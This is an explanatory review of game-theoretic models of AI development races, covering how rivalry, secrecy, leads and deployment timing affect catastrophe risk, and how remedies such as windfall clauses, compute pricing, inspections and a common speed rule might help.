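Secrecy means something different in each model. Emery-Xu and colleagues study hidden capabilities. Polborn's developers know what their rivals stand to gain but choose without seeing how much restraint the others show. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can sometimes slow its rivals by committing to slower and safer development, but only if the rivals believe the commitment.

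| Model | Do more rivals add danger? | Assumption behind the answer | Does secrecy add danger? | Assumption behind the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Yes, if the two-state model is extended to more equal rivals | Only the winner can cause a disaster, and each rival wins less often in a larger field | Published answer: yes, unless the race is highly decisive. Direct solution of one moderately decisive case: no | Luck calms close races, but the published ranking calculates private chances from capability instead of performance |
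| Polborn | A second rival does. A third does only if the prize exceeds the loss from catastrophe | The loosest developer sets the whole risk, and newcomers bring their own strength | Hidden restraint can; the model does not cover hidden capabilities | Several levels of restraint are equilibria, and developers who see each other's choices can settle on the safest |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Yes, when the same resources are split among more firms | A smaller firm gains more from each unit it moves from safety to speed | Hidden restraint can; hidden capabilities play no part in the result | Rivals slow down only in response to a commitment they believe |

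## Races over time, leads and the decision to stop

In the models described so far, each rival chooses once, but real developers watch one another for years and can speed up, hold back or stop in response. Economists first studied this in patent races. Fudenberg and Koh credit a 1983 paper by Fudenberg and three co-authors with introducing multi-stage races. They list it and two papers by Harris and Vickers among the studies of how firms get ahead, leapfrog rivals and discourage those behind them.

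### Why effort peaks when rivals are level

Suppose two equally able rivals compete for a prize of 100, which goes to the first to win two stages. Each stage is a raffle like the bakeries' contest. We can solve the race by working backwards from the last stage. If each rival has won a stage, the last stage is an ordinary raffle for 100, so each spends 25 and expects a net gain of 25. If one rival leads one stage to none, winning the next stage brings it 100 and losing leaves it in a tie worth 25, so it competes for the difference, 75. The laggard gets that tie if it wins and nothing if it loses, so it competes for only 25.

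| Stages won | First rival spends on the next stage | Second rival spends | First rival expects to gain from here | Second rival expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 1–0 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 67.2 | 1.6 |
| 1–1 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Spending falls when one rival gets ahead and rises to its highest level if the other catches up. A weaker rival also spends less in a one-shot contest, but in this race the rivals differ only in who won the first stage.

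If each stage is an all-pay auction, the laggard gives up completely. Two rivals who are tied in the last stage on average spend effort worth the whole prize, so neither expects to gain from a tie. The laggard therefore has no reason to catch up, and the leader wins the second stage with almost no effort, so the first stage decides the race. Leapfrogging would revive the competition, because a laggard that could win the whole prize with a breakthrough in the second stage would compete as hard as the leader.

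Cutting precautions is another way to compete harder, so these results suggest that safety suffers most when rivals are level. The 2013 model gives the same result when everyone knows everyone else's capability. But both assume that a laggard can only try harder or give up.

### Why a laggard may gamble

A laggard can also choose a plan with more variable results. Economists including Hvide, Cabral and Anderson have studied contests in which rivals make this choice.

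Suppose a laboratory can train its next model with a careful method, which gives an average score of 90 with a standard deviation of 5, or an unproven one, which gives an average of 85 with a standard deviation of 15. Scores are normally distributed in both cases, and the laboratory wins if it beats its rival's score.

| Rival's score | Chance of winning with the careful plan | Chance with the risky plan |
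|---|---|---|
| 80 | 98% | 63% |
| 90 | 50% | 37% |
| 95 | 16% | 25% |
| 100 | 2% | 16% |
| 110 | almost 0 | 5% |

The risky plan has a lower average score, but it is the better choice whenever the rival scores above 92.5. A laboratory that is behind gains nothing by losing more narrowly, so only its chance of a very good result matters. A leader should instead avoid risk. Gambling helps most when a laboratory is moderately behind, since one facing a rival score of 110 will probably lose whatever it does.

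A risky plan may also endanger everyone. Suppose a laboratory's payoff is 0 if it wins, −e if it loses, where e is its enmity, and −1 if there is a disaster. Against a rival score of 100, a laboratory with an enmity of 0.3 would choose the risky plan if the chance of disaster were at most 5 percent. With an enmity of 0.9, it would accept a chance of up to 50 percent, because it expects to lose anyway and a disaster is then only slightly worse than losing.

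### When catching up makes a race safer

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies this danger in a race between two states for a military or political advantage. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and may move up a level in each period. It can wait, or it can deploy any version of the technology up to its own level. More capable versions are more likely to win. In one example, a version at the limit of a state's knowledge has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster, compared with 1 percent for a version one level below. But a state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk.

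Suppose both states are at level 2. If both wait for level 3, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of −e/2, where e is enmity. One of them could instead deploy the level-1 version now, with a 13 percent chance of victory and a 1 percent chance of disaster, for a 14 percent chance of ending the race. Deploying adds 0.14 × e/2 to that state's expected payoff by reducing its risk of losing, and subtracts 0.01 for the risk of disaster. Deploying is the better choice if enmity is above 0.14.

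Suppose one state is still at level 1. The same version is at the limit of that state's knowledge, so the 14 percent consists of an 11 percent chance of disaster and a 3 percent chance of victory. If this laggard is sure to lose by waiting, deploying adds 0.14e to its expected payoff and subtracts 0.11, which is worthwhile if enmity (e) is above 0.79. A laggard with a chance of catching up would be more willing to wait.

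Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern in the full model:

- If enmity is low enough, both states wait until the technology is safe.
- At moderate enmity, or if the laggard's technology is unlikely to work, the laggard waits. Catching up then raises the risk, because it gives the laggard something worth deploying.
- If enmity is high and the laggard's technology works fairly well, the laggard gambles. Catching up then lowers the risk, because it can deploy an equally capable version more safely.

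The leader may respond to a reckless laggard by deploying sooner, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

Stafford and colleagues compare a race between levels 2 and 1 with a race between levels 2 and 2, so the laggard in the closer race also knows more. Part of the improvement comes from that knowledge, so the result supports close races less than it first appears to. It wouldn't justify narrowing a gap by holding back the leader's understanding of its own technology.

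Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can raise the overall risk. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, states always deploy the most powerful version they can if its chance of disaster is below about 17 percent. If the chance is above about 20 percent, they can settle on an equilibrium in which neither deploys it before mastering the technology. Safety research that cuts the chance from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make the race more dangerous. This is less likely at high enmity, because the states would deploy their most powerful versions anyway. These results describe the least dangerous equilibrium available, so the risk could be higher.

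### When firms stop advancing

The states in that model choose when to use a technology, while the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* choose when to stop developing one. Both firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. Each earns a continuing stream of profit that rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The *hazard rate*, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time if none has happened yet, depends on the more advanced of the two firms' technologies. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good, but none can happen once both have stopped.

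If a little more development would raise all of a firm's future profits by 1 percent but has a 2 percent chance of destroying them, the firm does better to stop, however large the profits are. In general, if its rival is standing still, a firm stops when the proportional rise in profit from advancing falls to the hazard rate.

Suppose two firms divide a fixed stream of profit by the difference form, with decisiveness k = 0.2. A firm's proportional gain from advancing is then 0.2 times its rival's market share, since that share is what the firm can still take. Let the hazard rate be 0.02t, where t is the level of the leading technology.

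When the firms are level, each has half the market and gains at a rate of 0.1, which equals the hazard rate when t is 5. If the rival had stayed at zero, the firm would already have taken part of the rival's share, so it would have less left to gain and would stop at about 3.4. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the more advanced firm stops between these two points in every equilibrium. If one firm stops at 3, for example, the other continues to about 4.3.

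Development cannot go past 5 because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop and will then prefer to stop too. Development cannot end before 3.4 because the last active firm always has at least as much to gain from continuing as it would against a rival at zero.

The cumulative chance of disaster is 11 percent if development ends at 3.4 and 22 percent if it ends at 5. Both firms would do better to stop at the start, because if they advance together, each still has half of the same market. But if both planned to stop, either would gain by continuing alone.

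Doubling k to 0.4 raises the upper limit from 5 to 10, where the cumulative risk is 63 percent, but raises the lower limit only from 3.4 to 3.7. A more decisive market gives firms that are level more reason to continue, but it also lets a firm that is far ahead take most of the market early, after which it has little left to gain.

The timing also depends on how quickly danger grows. Gan assumes that three quarters of the hazard in an 18-month race comes in the last three months. Under that assumption, firms following this rule would have little reason to stop until late in the race.

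The rule changes if the technology remains dangerous after development stops. Stopping then spares a firm only the further increase in risk. Fudenberg and Koh show that, before a firm will stop, the proportional gain must fall below the growth of the hazard rate divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard rate. In the example, with a discount rate of 0.1, two level firms would lose by advancing a little when t is below 5 and gain when it is above 5, the reverse of the earlier result. Firms that already face a high risk have less future profit to protect, so they have less reason to avoid adding to the risk.

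### Slow news and distrust

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. When one firm stops first, the other keeps taking its customers and adding to the danger until the news arrives. If news is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

Their numerical example has a hazard rate of 1, so with time measured in years, disaster comes after a year of racing on average. Advancing raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.5 a year, the rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25, and the discount rate is 0.1. If both firms stop now, each gets the equivalent of 10 years of current profit. If both race forever, each gets 1.2 years' worth. By their formula, endless racing becomes an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average. Slow news alone is a small obstacle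 to stopping in this example, because even a chance that the rival will follow is worth a lot compared with near-certain disaster.

Even when news travels faster, the firms may go past the point at which both want to stop, because each would rather the other stopped first. But if news travels fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops, whatever happens. With the same numbers and an average delay of two years, their formulas give these results:

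| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| 9% to 17% | Willing firms may stop at once or race forever |
| Above 17% | Two willing firms are unlikely to race forever if the chance is well above this level |

At a 50 percent chance, two willing firms race forever with a probability of at most 4 percent. These thresholds are low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing in this example. Firms that gain less from stopping together would need more trust.

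Faster news of whether a rival has stopped can hurt when trust is low. Suppose two firms plan to stop on the same day, and each thinks there is an 8 percent chance that the other is willing to stop. Either firm could instead keep going until it has proof that the other stopped. Waiting is dangerous if proof takes years, so the firm keeps to the plan, but if proof comes quickly, waiting adds little danger and neither firm keeps to it. In this example, the plan works only when the average delay before proof arrives is longer than about 2.3 years. Once the delay falls below about seven months, a firm does better by stopping first, because a willing rival would follow so quickly.

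This is a reason to be careful with partial improvements in monitoring, but it depends on trust falling within a narrow range and on stopping being permanent. If firms could resume, the 5 in the earlier example would no longer be a strict limit. The threat of resuming could support more racing, or it could help firms agree to stop earlier.

### When firms can slow down and speed up again

In their second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh allow firms to slow down and resume. Safety research advances at a constant speed, slower than the firms' top speed, and the firms are in danger only while the leader is ahead of safety research. Firms can race at top speed or *pace*, which means advancing only as fast as safety research does.

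In one example, safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. Each unit of a firm's own capability adds 2 to its profit, and each unit of its rival's capability subtracts 1. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's capability grows by an extra half unit per unit of time, which raises the growth rate of each firm's profit by 0.5. When the hazard is below 0.5, racing is therefore better for both firms, and they cannot sustain pacing.

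A leader facing a rival that always races has a different choice. If it paces for a while, it avoids the hazard until the rival catches up, but its own capability grows more slowly by half a unit per unit of time, which costs it 1 in profit growth. It therefore keeps racing unless the hazard is above 1. This gives three cases:

| Hazard rate | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both possible |
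| Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing |

(When the hazard rises with the distance beyond safety, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.)

At a hazard of 0.9, the firms face a coordination problem. Pacing together is worth 0.40 per unit of initial profit, and racing together is worth 0.345. But in the example, a firm with a slight lead gets only 0.340 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, so no firm wants to slow down alone.

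Under the pacing strategy, a leader waits for the laggard to catch up, and then both move at the speed of safety research. The leader gives up its advantage because it expects a safe future in return. This works only if the firms start before capability has gone too far beyond safety. Otherwise, the leader would rather keep racing than wait for safety research to catch up, because waiting would mean a long period without growth while the danger continued.

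Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety research moved at 90 percent of the firms' top speed, the two cutoffs would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2, because racing would bring little extra growth.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. Suppose a firm's internal models affect profits and risk, and become visible to its rival, only when it deploys them after a fixed lag. A firm can then race in secret for the length of the lag and build a lead that its rival cannot undo by racing later. With the profit figures above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, the formulas in the paper give the longest lag at which pacing can last:

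| Hazard rate | Longest lag that allows pacing | Average time until disaster under racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | none | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 1.7 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 1.1 |
| 1 or more | any | 1 or less |

Secrecy matters most when the danger is moderate. At a hazard of 0.6, the risk of catastrophe only just outweighs the extra growth, so even a small secret lead is enough to tempt a firm to race. At a hazard of 1 or more, the danger is great enough that a firm holds back even if it could race unseen. It is also an equilibrium at every lag for both firms to race, so openness makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

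### Deploying first or waiting to learn

A rival's deployment can also show whether a similar technology is safe. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can each deploy now, or run tests and deploy later. If a deployed product turns out to be unsafe, its owner withdraws it after one period. The firms build on similar methods, so their risks may be related.

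Suppose each product has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe. A safe product earns 1 per period if it has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs its owner 1, so deploying now loses 0.1 on average. If tests are perfect, the two firms would earn the most in total by waiting. But a firm that deploys a safe product first keeps 80 percent of the later market instead of 50 percent. If the products are always either both safe or both unsafe, there is a 45 percent chance that the firms will compete later, and the early start is worth 0.45 × 0.3, or 0.135. This is more than the 0.1 loss, so both firms deploy immediately, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom.

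If the risks are unrelated, the chance that both products are safe falls to 20 percent and the early start is worth only 0.06. Waiting is then an equilibrium. Deploying together is also an equilibrium, because the firms share the expected loss. Similar technology makes rushing more likely because a firm with a safe product is more likely to face a competitor that also has one.

With imperfect tests, the firms may instead be too slow to deploy. Suppose the two products share the same risk, which is now 60 percent, tests detect an unsafe product 75 percent of the time, and the first firm to deploy keeps only 55 percent of the market. If one firm deploys immediately, the other learns from the result whether its own product is safe. The first firm expects 0.02 and the second 0.18, for a total of 0.20. If both wait, each expects 0.07, for a total of 0.14. The total is higher when one firm goes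 first, but neither wants to because the firm that did so would expect less than if both waited.

A firm can learn from a rival's failure only if it survives that failure, so the model suits faulty products and limited accidents better than a catastrophe that ends both firms. "Too slow" here also refers to the firms' profits, and the same delay may be good for society if most of the harm falls on other people.

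*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by David Tan, reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about deployment. It models two states racing to deploy AGI, where a failed deployment harms both equally. Suppose deployment costs 10 and has an 80 percent chance of being safe, the winner takes the full value of AGI, and each player loses 100 in a catastrophe. A player's expected loss from a catastrophe is 20 whether it or its rival deploys first, so that loss doesn't affect its choice. Deploying first is better whenever AGI is worth more than 12.5, because 80 percent of that value then exceeds the deployment cost of 10.

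However, deployment has a positive expected payoff only if AGI is worth more than 37.5. In the "suicide region" between 12.5 and 37.5, players deploy at an expected loss. If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000 instead of 100, the upper limit rises to 262.5 while the lower one stays at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

A player that thinks itself safer than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it believes its own deployment has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 percent chance, going first lowers its expected loss from catastrophe by 10. This offsets the whole cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing.

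The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the other deploys immediately with the same chance of failure. Tan defends this assumption by saying that the model describes a race already under way, and contrasts the model with earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if a disaster would be bad enough. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can lead its rival to stop, so stopping reduces the danger, and firms stop sooner when the hazard is higher. So whether danger deters a developer depends on whether its restraint would change what its rival does.

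Tan uses the language of financial options, in which waiting has value because uncertainty may resolve. In the model, the value of AGI moves randomly over time. But Tan finds the two limits by comparing payoffs at a single moment, and leaves the value of waiting to later work. So the result doesn't show that players would reject a delay that gave both time to make deployment safer.

### What changes when the prize can grow

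The multistage race and the model of Stafford and colleagues keep a fixed prize for one winner. Tan's race is similar, but the value of the prize changes before anyone claims it. Choi and colleagues drop the fixed prize and let both firms profit, with shares that depend on safety and order of entry. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also drops it, because both firms' profits grow when they advance together. *Racing to Ruin* covers both fixed and growing profits, so its market-share example can show how the two cases differ.

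In this example, k is still 0.2 and the hazard rate is still 0.02t, but a firm's own progress also makes its market more valuable, at a rate of 0.1 per unit of technology.

| Total profit | Stopping point that is best for both firms | Where development stops in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | 3.4 to 5 |
| Grows with technology | 5 | 7 to 10 |

Rivalry causes all of the danger when the total is fixed, because the firms as a group gain nothing from development. If the total grows, firms that cooperated perfectly would still choose some danger. They would stop at 5 and accept a 22 percent chance of disaster, because they count only their own profits. An agreement to stop there would lower the risk from somewhere between 39 and 63 percent to 22 percent, but it wouldn't protect anyone else who stood to lose from a disaster.

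## What models say about remedies

Developers in these models cut corners because winning is worth more than losing and because each bears only part of the danger it adds. A remedy can shrink the gap between winning and losing, change how much developers give up to be safe, punish carelessness, or take the choice of speed away from developers.

### Sharing the prize

A windfall clause would narrow the gap between the payoffs from winning and losing. Under this proposal, which O'Keefe and colleagues published in 2020, AI developers promise in advance to donate a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. Bova and colleagues added such a promise to the 2013 race model.

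Let t be the share of the prize that the winner donates, and let d be how much worse a firm finds donating the money than keeping it, on the same scale as enmity, e. A winner with safety s has an expected payoff of (1 − td)s. A loser expects the same amount minus (1 − t)es, because its enmity applies only to what the winner keeps. When t is 1, winning and losing have the same expected payoff, so nobody gains by cutting corners and every firm expects 1 − d.

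Firms should therefore sign if 1 − d exceeds their expected payoff without a clause. With two firms, an enmity of 0.5, µ = 2 and public capabilities, the risk of disaster is 23 percent, and each firm's expected payoff before it learns its capability is 0.58, so it should sign if d is below 0.42. With five firms, the risk rises to 45 percent and the expected payoff falls to 0.33, so each should sign if d is below 0.67. The five firms would therefore sign even if they disliked the donation somewhat more than a rival's victory.

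In the model, the clause takes effect only if every firm signs, so no firm can benefit from its rivals' caution while keeping its own profits. Firms must also expect the winner to pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner's profits might make it powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings, but they argue that firms would have no incentive to leave the clause partway through a race.

Their payoffs don't support that for the leader. Suppose two firms have promised the whole prize and d is 0.3, so each expects 0.7. Once capabilities are known, a leader without a clause would expect a payoff equal to its safety, which is the capability gap divided by 0.5, capped at 1. It would therefore do better without the clause in the 68 percent of races where the gap is above 0.35. The laggard would always want to keep the clause, because it can expect at most 0.5 without one.

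A clause can require a smaller donation if firms negotiate it after learning their capabilities. If the capability gap is 0.2, the leader's safety without a clause is 0.4. A promise to donate 68 percent is enough for complete safety, and it raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.8 and the laggard's from 0.2 to 0.64. But a leader that is more than 0.5 ahead would take full precautions anyway, so it has no reason to sign.

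### Changing what speed and safety cost

Developers need enormous amounts of computing power, so a government or supplier that can influence its price can influence the race. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled rivals who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. The ratio form with a decisiveness of 1 picks the winner. A rival's odds of avoiding disaster are

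A · (computing power spent on safety)^α / (performance)^θ

where performance is B · (computing power spent on performance)^β. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a rival with 9 to 1 odds of avoiding disaster doubles its spending on both safety and performance. If θ is 0.5, the extra safety work more than offsets the risk from higher performance, and the odds improve to 10.7 to 1. If θ is 1.5, the odds worsen to 7.6 to 1. Jensen and colleagues find that, among identical rivals, more expensive computing power makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. They found this by solving the model by computer for many combinations of values and did not prove it mathematically.

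A tax on computing power could therefore help or harm, and knowing developers' costs is not enough to tell which. To illustrate the case where cheaper computing power helps, Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved similarly with size. This is weak evidence about catastrophe, since a chatbot that gives harmless answers now may still be hard to control once it is far more capable.

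Subsidizing a single developer, by contrast, can push the risk toward zero. If that developer's computing power is cheap enough, its rivals cannot compete, and it can spend freely on safety. This result depends on a fixed prize, because a developer that valued performance for its own sake would still have a reason to hurry.

Smaller subsidies are less reliable. In one example, one rival is twice as productive as the other and a subsidy halves the price of computing power. When θ is moderately high, the safest choice is to subsidise the more productive rival, which widens its lead, or nobody if θ is higher still. Helping the more cautious developer can also backfire. When only the winner can cause a disaster, it is safer to subsidise a developer that thinks safety is difficult than a rival that thinks it is trivially easy, but this is not always true if their beliefs are closer.

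### Catching developers who cut corners

Economists who study doping, plagiarism and creative accounting have asked how often an organiser must inspect contestants to keep them honest (e.g. Gilpatric 2011, *Cheating in contests*). The basic calculation needs only a tournament with two equal rivals.

Let G be the gap between the winning and losing prizes, and suppose that skipping a precaution raises a rival's chance of winning by a. Inspectors catch a cheat with probability q and impose a fine F. If the fine is the only punishment, cheating does not pay when

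qF ≥ aG

The expected fine must therefore grow in proportion to the prize gap. If the inspectors also take the prize away from a cheat, it wins only when they miss it, with probability (1 − q)(1/2 + a). Comparing this with an honest rival's one-half chance gives

q ≥ aG / ((1/2 + a)G + F)

The table shows the inspection rate needed when skipping a precaution raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points and the fine is 100.

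| Prize gap | Fine only | Fine and loss of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 12% |
| 400 | 80% | 21% |
| 1,000 | no rate is enough | 25% |

A fixed fine no longer deters cutting corners once the prize is large enough, but the penalty of losing the prize grows with the prize. With that penalty and no fine, an inspection rate of 29 percent would be enough here at any prize. For an AI developer, the equivalent penalty would be a ban on selling the system, which would have to come before the developer had earned most of its profits or caused a disaster.

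Whether inspections deter cheating also depends on who gets the forfeited prize. Suppose there is no fine and nobody gets the prize if the winner is caught cheating. At inspection rates between 29 and 40 percent, each rival is then honest if it expects the other to be honest, but cheats if it expects the other to cheat, because an honest loser gains nothing when the winner is caught. *Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments* finds that giving the prize to the best honest performer reduces this problem. In the example, honesty is then the best choice at any inspection rate above 29 percent, whatever the rival does.

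*Cheating and enforcement in asymmetric rank-order tournaments* finds that when one rival is ahead, the leader has more incentive to cheat if audits are rare, and the laggard has more if they are frequent. Suppose the leader wins 84 percent of honest contests, and cheating improves either rival's performance by as much as the leader is ahead. If the laggard is honest, cheating raises the leader's chance of winning by only 14 percentage points. If the laggard cheats, the leader's chance falls to 50 percent, and cheating too raises it by 34 points. Rare audits make the laggard more likely to cheat, so the leader has more reason to cheat to keep its lead. The laggard gains 34 points by cheating against an honest leader, but only 14 against a cheating one.

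The same article finds that auditing both rivals or neither works better than separate audits. If both rivals cheat, separate audits may catch only one and let the other win. Joint audits prevent this. Audits that depend on who was ahead at the start, or on who won, can also deter all cheating at a lower cost than auditing both rivals equally.

But stricter enforcement can backfire. *Why Zero Tolerance Of Misconduct Is Undesirable In Contests* shows that banning all misconduct may not minimise it. *Cheating in contests* (2016), a paper on doping that shares its title with Gilpatric's article, shows that more monitoring or a smaller prize can increase doping when drugs are a substitute for legitimate effort.

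### When enforcing safety slows useful work

Rules also have a downside when the danger is small. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied this in *To regulate or not*, using an evolutionary simulation in which many developers race in pairs and tend to copy those that earn more. Unsafe developers move v times as fast as safe ones. A developer that always skips precautions has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings.

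In a short race, the final prize matters far more than anything developers earn along the way. If the average prize per round for a safe race is 1, the developers earn approximately:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | (1 − p)v | (1 − p)v/2 |

Developers as a group earn more if all are safe when 1/2 > (1 − p)v/2, or p > 1 − 1/v. But safe behaviour spreads only if it earns more on average against both kinds of rival, which requires a higher threshold, p > 1 − 1/(3v). When unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast (v = 1.5), the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent.

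| Risk of a setback | What developers copy | What enforcing safety does to average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe work | Lowers them |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe work | Raises them |
| Above 78% | Safe work | Has little effect |

Forcing every developer to be safe would reduce average earnings by about a quarter at a risk of 10 percent, because the prize would take longer to arrive, but would raise them by a third at a risk of 50 percent. Regulation helps over a wider range of risks when each race has more developers, since one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones.

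In a very long race, income along the way matters more than the final prize, and developers can be too cautious. Han and colleagues give an example in which each round's market is worth 4 and safety costs 1. If inspectors expose half of all unsafe work, safe behaviour spreads at any level of risk. But when the risk is below a third, developers would earn more if all of them were unsafe, so less monitoring would increase their earnings.

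Han and colleagues report that the short-race results also hold when a setback harms the other participants, but their model counts only the developers' earnings, not losses to anyone outside the race. A regulator who cared about bystanders would therefore want to enforce safety at lower levels of risk. The three zones are more useful for showing that the right rule depends on the risk than for locating the thresholds.

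*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which safe developers can punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down, or reward safe ones by helping them speed up. Either action slows the developer that takes it. Punishment can reduce unsafe work, but it can also slow innovation that the group would benefit from. In several scenarios, rewards keep development safe while making it faster. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) also finds that unconditional punishment can lower welfare in a short race. Its alternative is to let developers signal their intentions by committing to safe procedures.

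A regulator might not need to constrain every developer. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) modelled the same race on networks where a few developers have many more connections than the rest. Unsafe work became less common in short races, and the best-connected developers were more often safe. Making a few of them permanently safe led many others to copy them. Unsafe work declined only gradually when the risk was low enough for it to be useful. In long races, making just the best-connected developer (0.1 percent of the population) permanently safe was usually enough to make everyone safe, even when this held back useful innovation.

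The effect depends on well-connected developers earning more because they take part in more races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of connections, the results were close to those without a network. Their simulations had between 100 and 1,024 developers, while a handful of companies lead in AI. Regulating only the most influential developers helps little when they are the only ones in the race.

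### A common limit on speed

In Gan's calibrated model, three laboratories face a common hazard, and each chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Safety knowledge accumulates, so a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36 percent of what it would have been. Laboratories that go more slowly therefore reach each stage better prepared, but they also spend longer exposed to its hazard. In the baseline, the better preparation outweighs the longer exposure.

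The difference form gives each laboratory's chance of winning the commercial prize, using arrival dates instead of effort. At the fitted decisiveness of k = 0.075 per month, a laboratory that arrives a year before two rivals who arrive together has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with a third if all three arrive at the same time. The prize is half of the industry's potential gain, and the laboratories share the other half equally.

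Gan finds the speed by comparing the costs and benefits of one more month of delay. Each month costs the laboratories 0.25 percent of their future earnings, because they receive the money later. Under a common rule, no laboratory loses ground to a rival, so they gain by slowing down until another month would reduce the total hazard by only 0.25 percentage points. (The total hazard adds up the monthly rates, so it can exceed 100 percent.) A laboratory that slows down alone also loses some of its chance at the prize, which costs it another 2.5 percent a month, and it affects only its own third of the industry's hazard. It therefore gains from another month only if the same delay by every laboratory would reduce the total hazard by at least 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3, percentage points.

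| Situation | Share spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all of its own hazard, but the contest remains | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| The contest is gone, but each counts a third of its hazard | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
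| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first accounts for 63 of those points, or 91 percent of the reduction. If laboratories already count the full hazard of their own research, removing the contest accounts for only 39 percent. The two shares average 65 percent. The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates gives three times as much weight to every benefit of speed, including a better chance at the prize.

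The 75 percent is an input to the model and, like the 18 months, comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent instead, a common rule would lower it to 3.8 percent. The contest would then account for 69 percent of the reduction if removed first and 20 percent if removed second, averaging 44 percent.

The contest's role is also large partly because Gan set its strength so that racing laboratories would spend half of their computing power on capability research. Impatience and disregard for others' losses explain only 0.75 of the 8.3 points, so the contest had to explain the rest. If real laboratories hurry because they think the danger is small, or because new models bring in revenue immediately, this method would wrongly attribute their speed to the contest. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below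 about 11.8 percent, no strength of contest fits the assumed research share, because impatience and disregard for others' losses already push laboratories above that share and a contest would push them further.

The 69-month figure depends on the model's assumptions that laboratories earn nothing from customers during the race and that society gains nothing from having better AI sooner. Devoting 0.06 percent of computing power to capability research is close to stopping it, and this is the laboratories' best choice only because they lose so little from delay. The 12-month limit on delay is closer to what a government might consider, and it leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

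Restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a common rule. If one laboratory cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop 27 percent as large as the one from a common rule. A voluntary agreement among all three would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again.

Complete openness would achieve as much as the common rule. It would end the contest, and it would also make each laboratory bear the full hazard its research adds, because that research would advance all three laboratories. But Gan assumes laboratories publish everything and does not explain why they would. Any laboratory could gain a lead by keeping a discovery to itself, so openness would need enforcement too.

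### What the White House Accord changes

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, set up an internal team to check those controls, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI or require them to publish audit results.

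Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each laboratory would still gain as much from speeding up. The accord could make the race safer by increasing safety research. If every laboratory used 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. With the same share used for safety, a common rule would lower the chance to 4.1 percent. Laboratories would offset part of the benefit by raising the share used for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, taking the computing power from customers.

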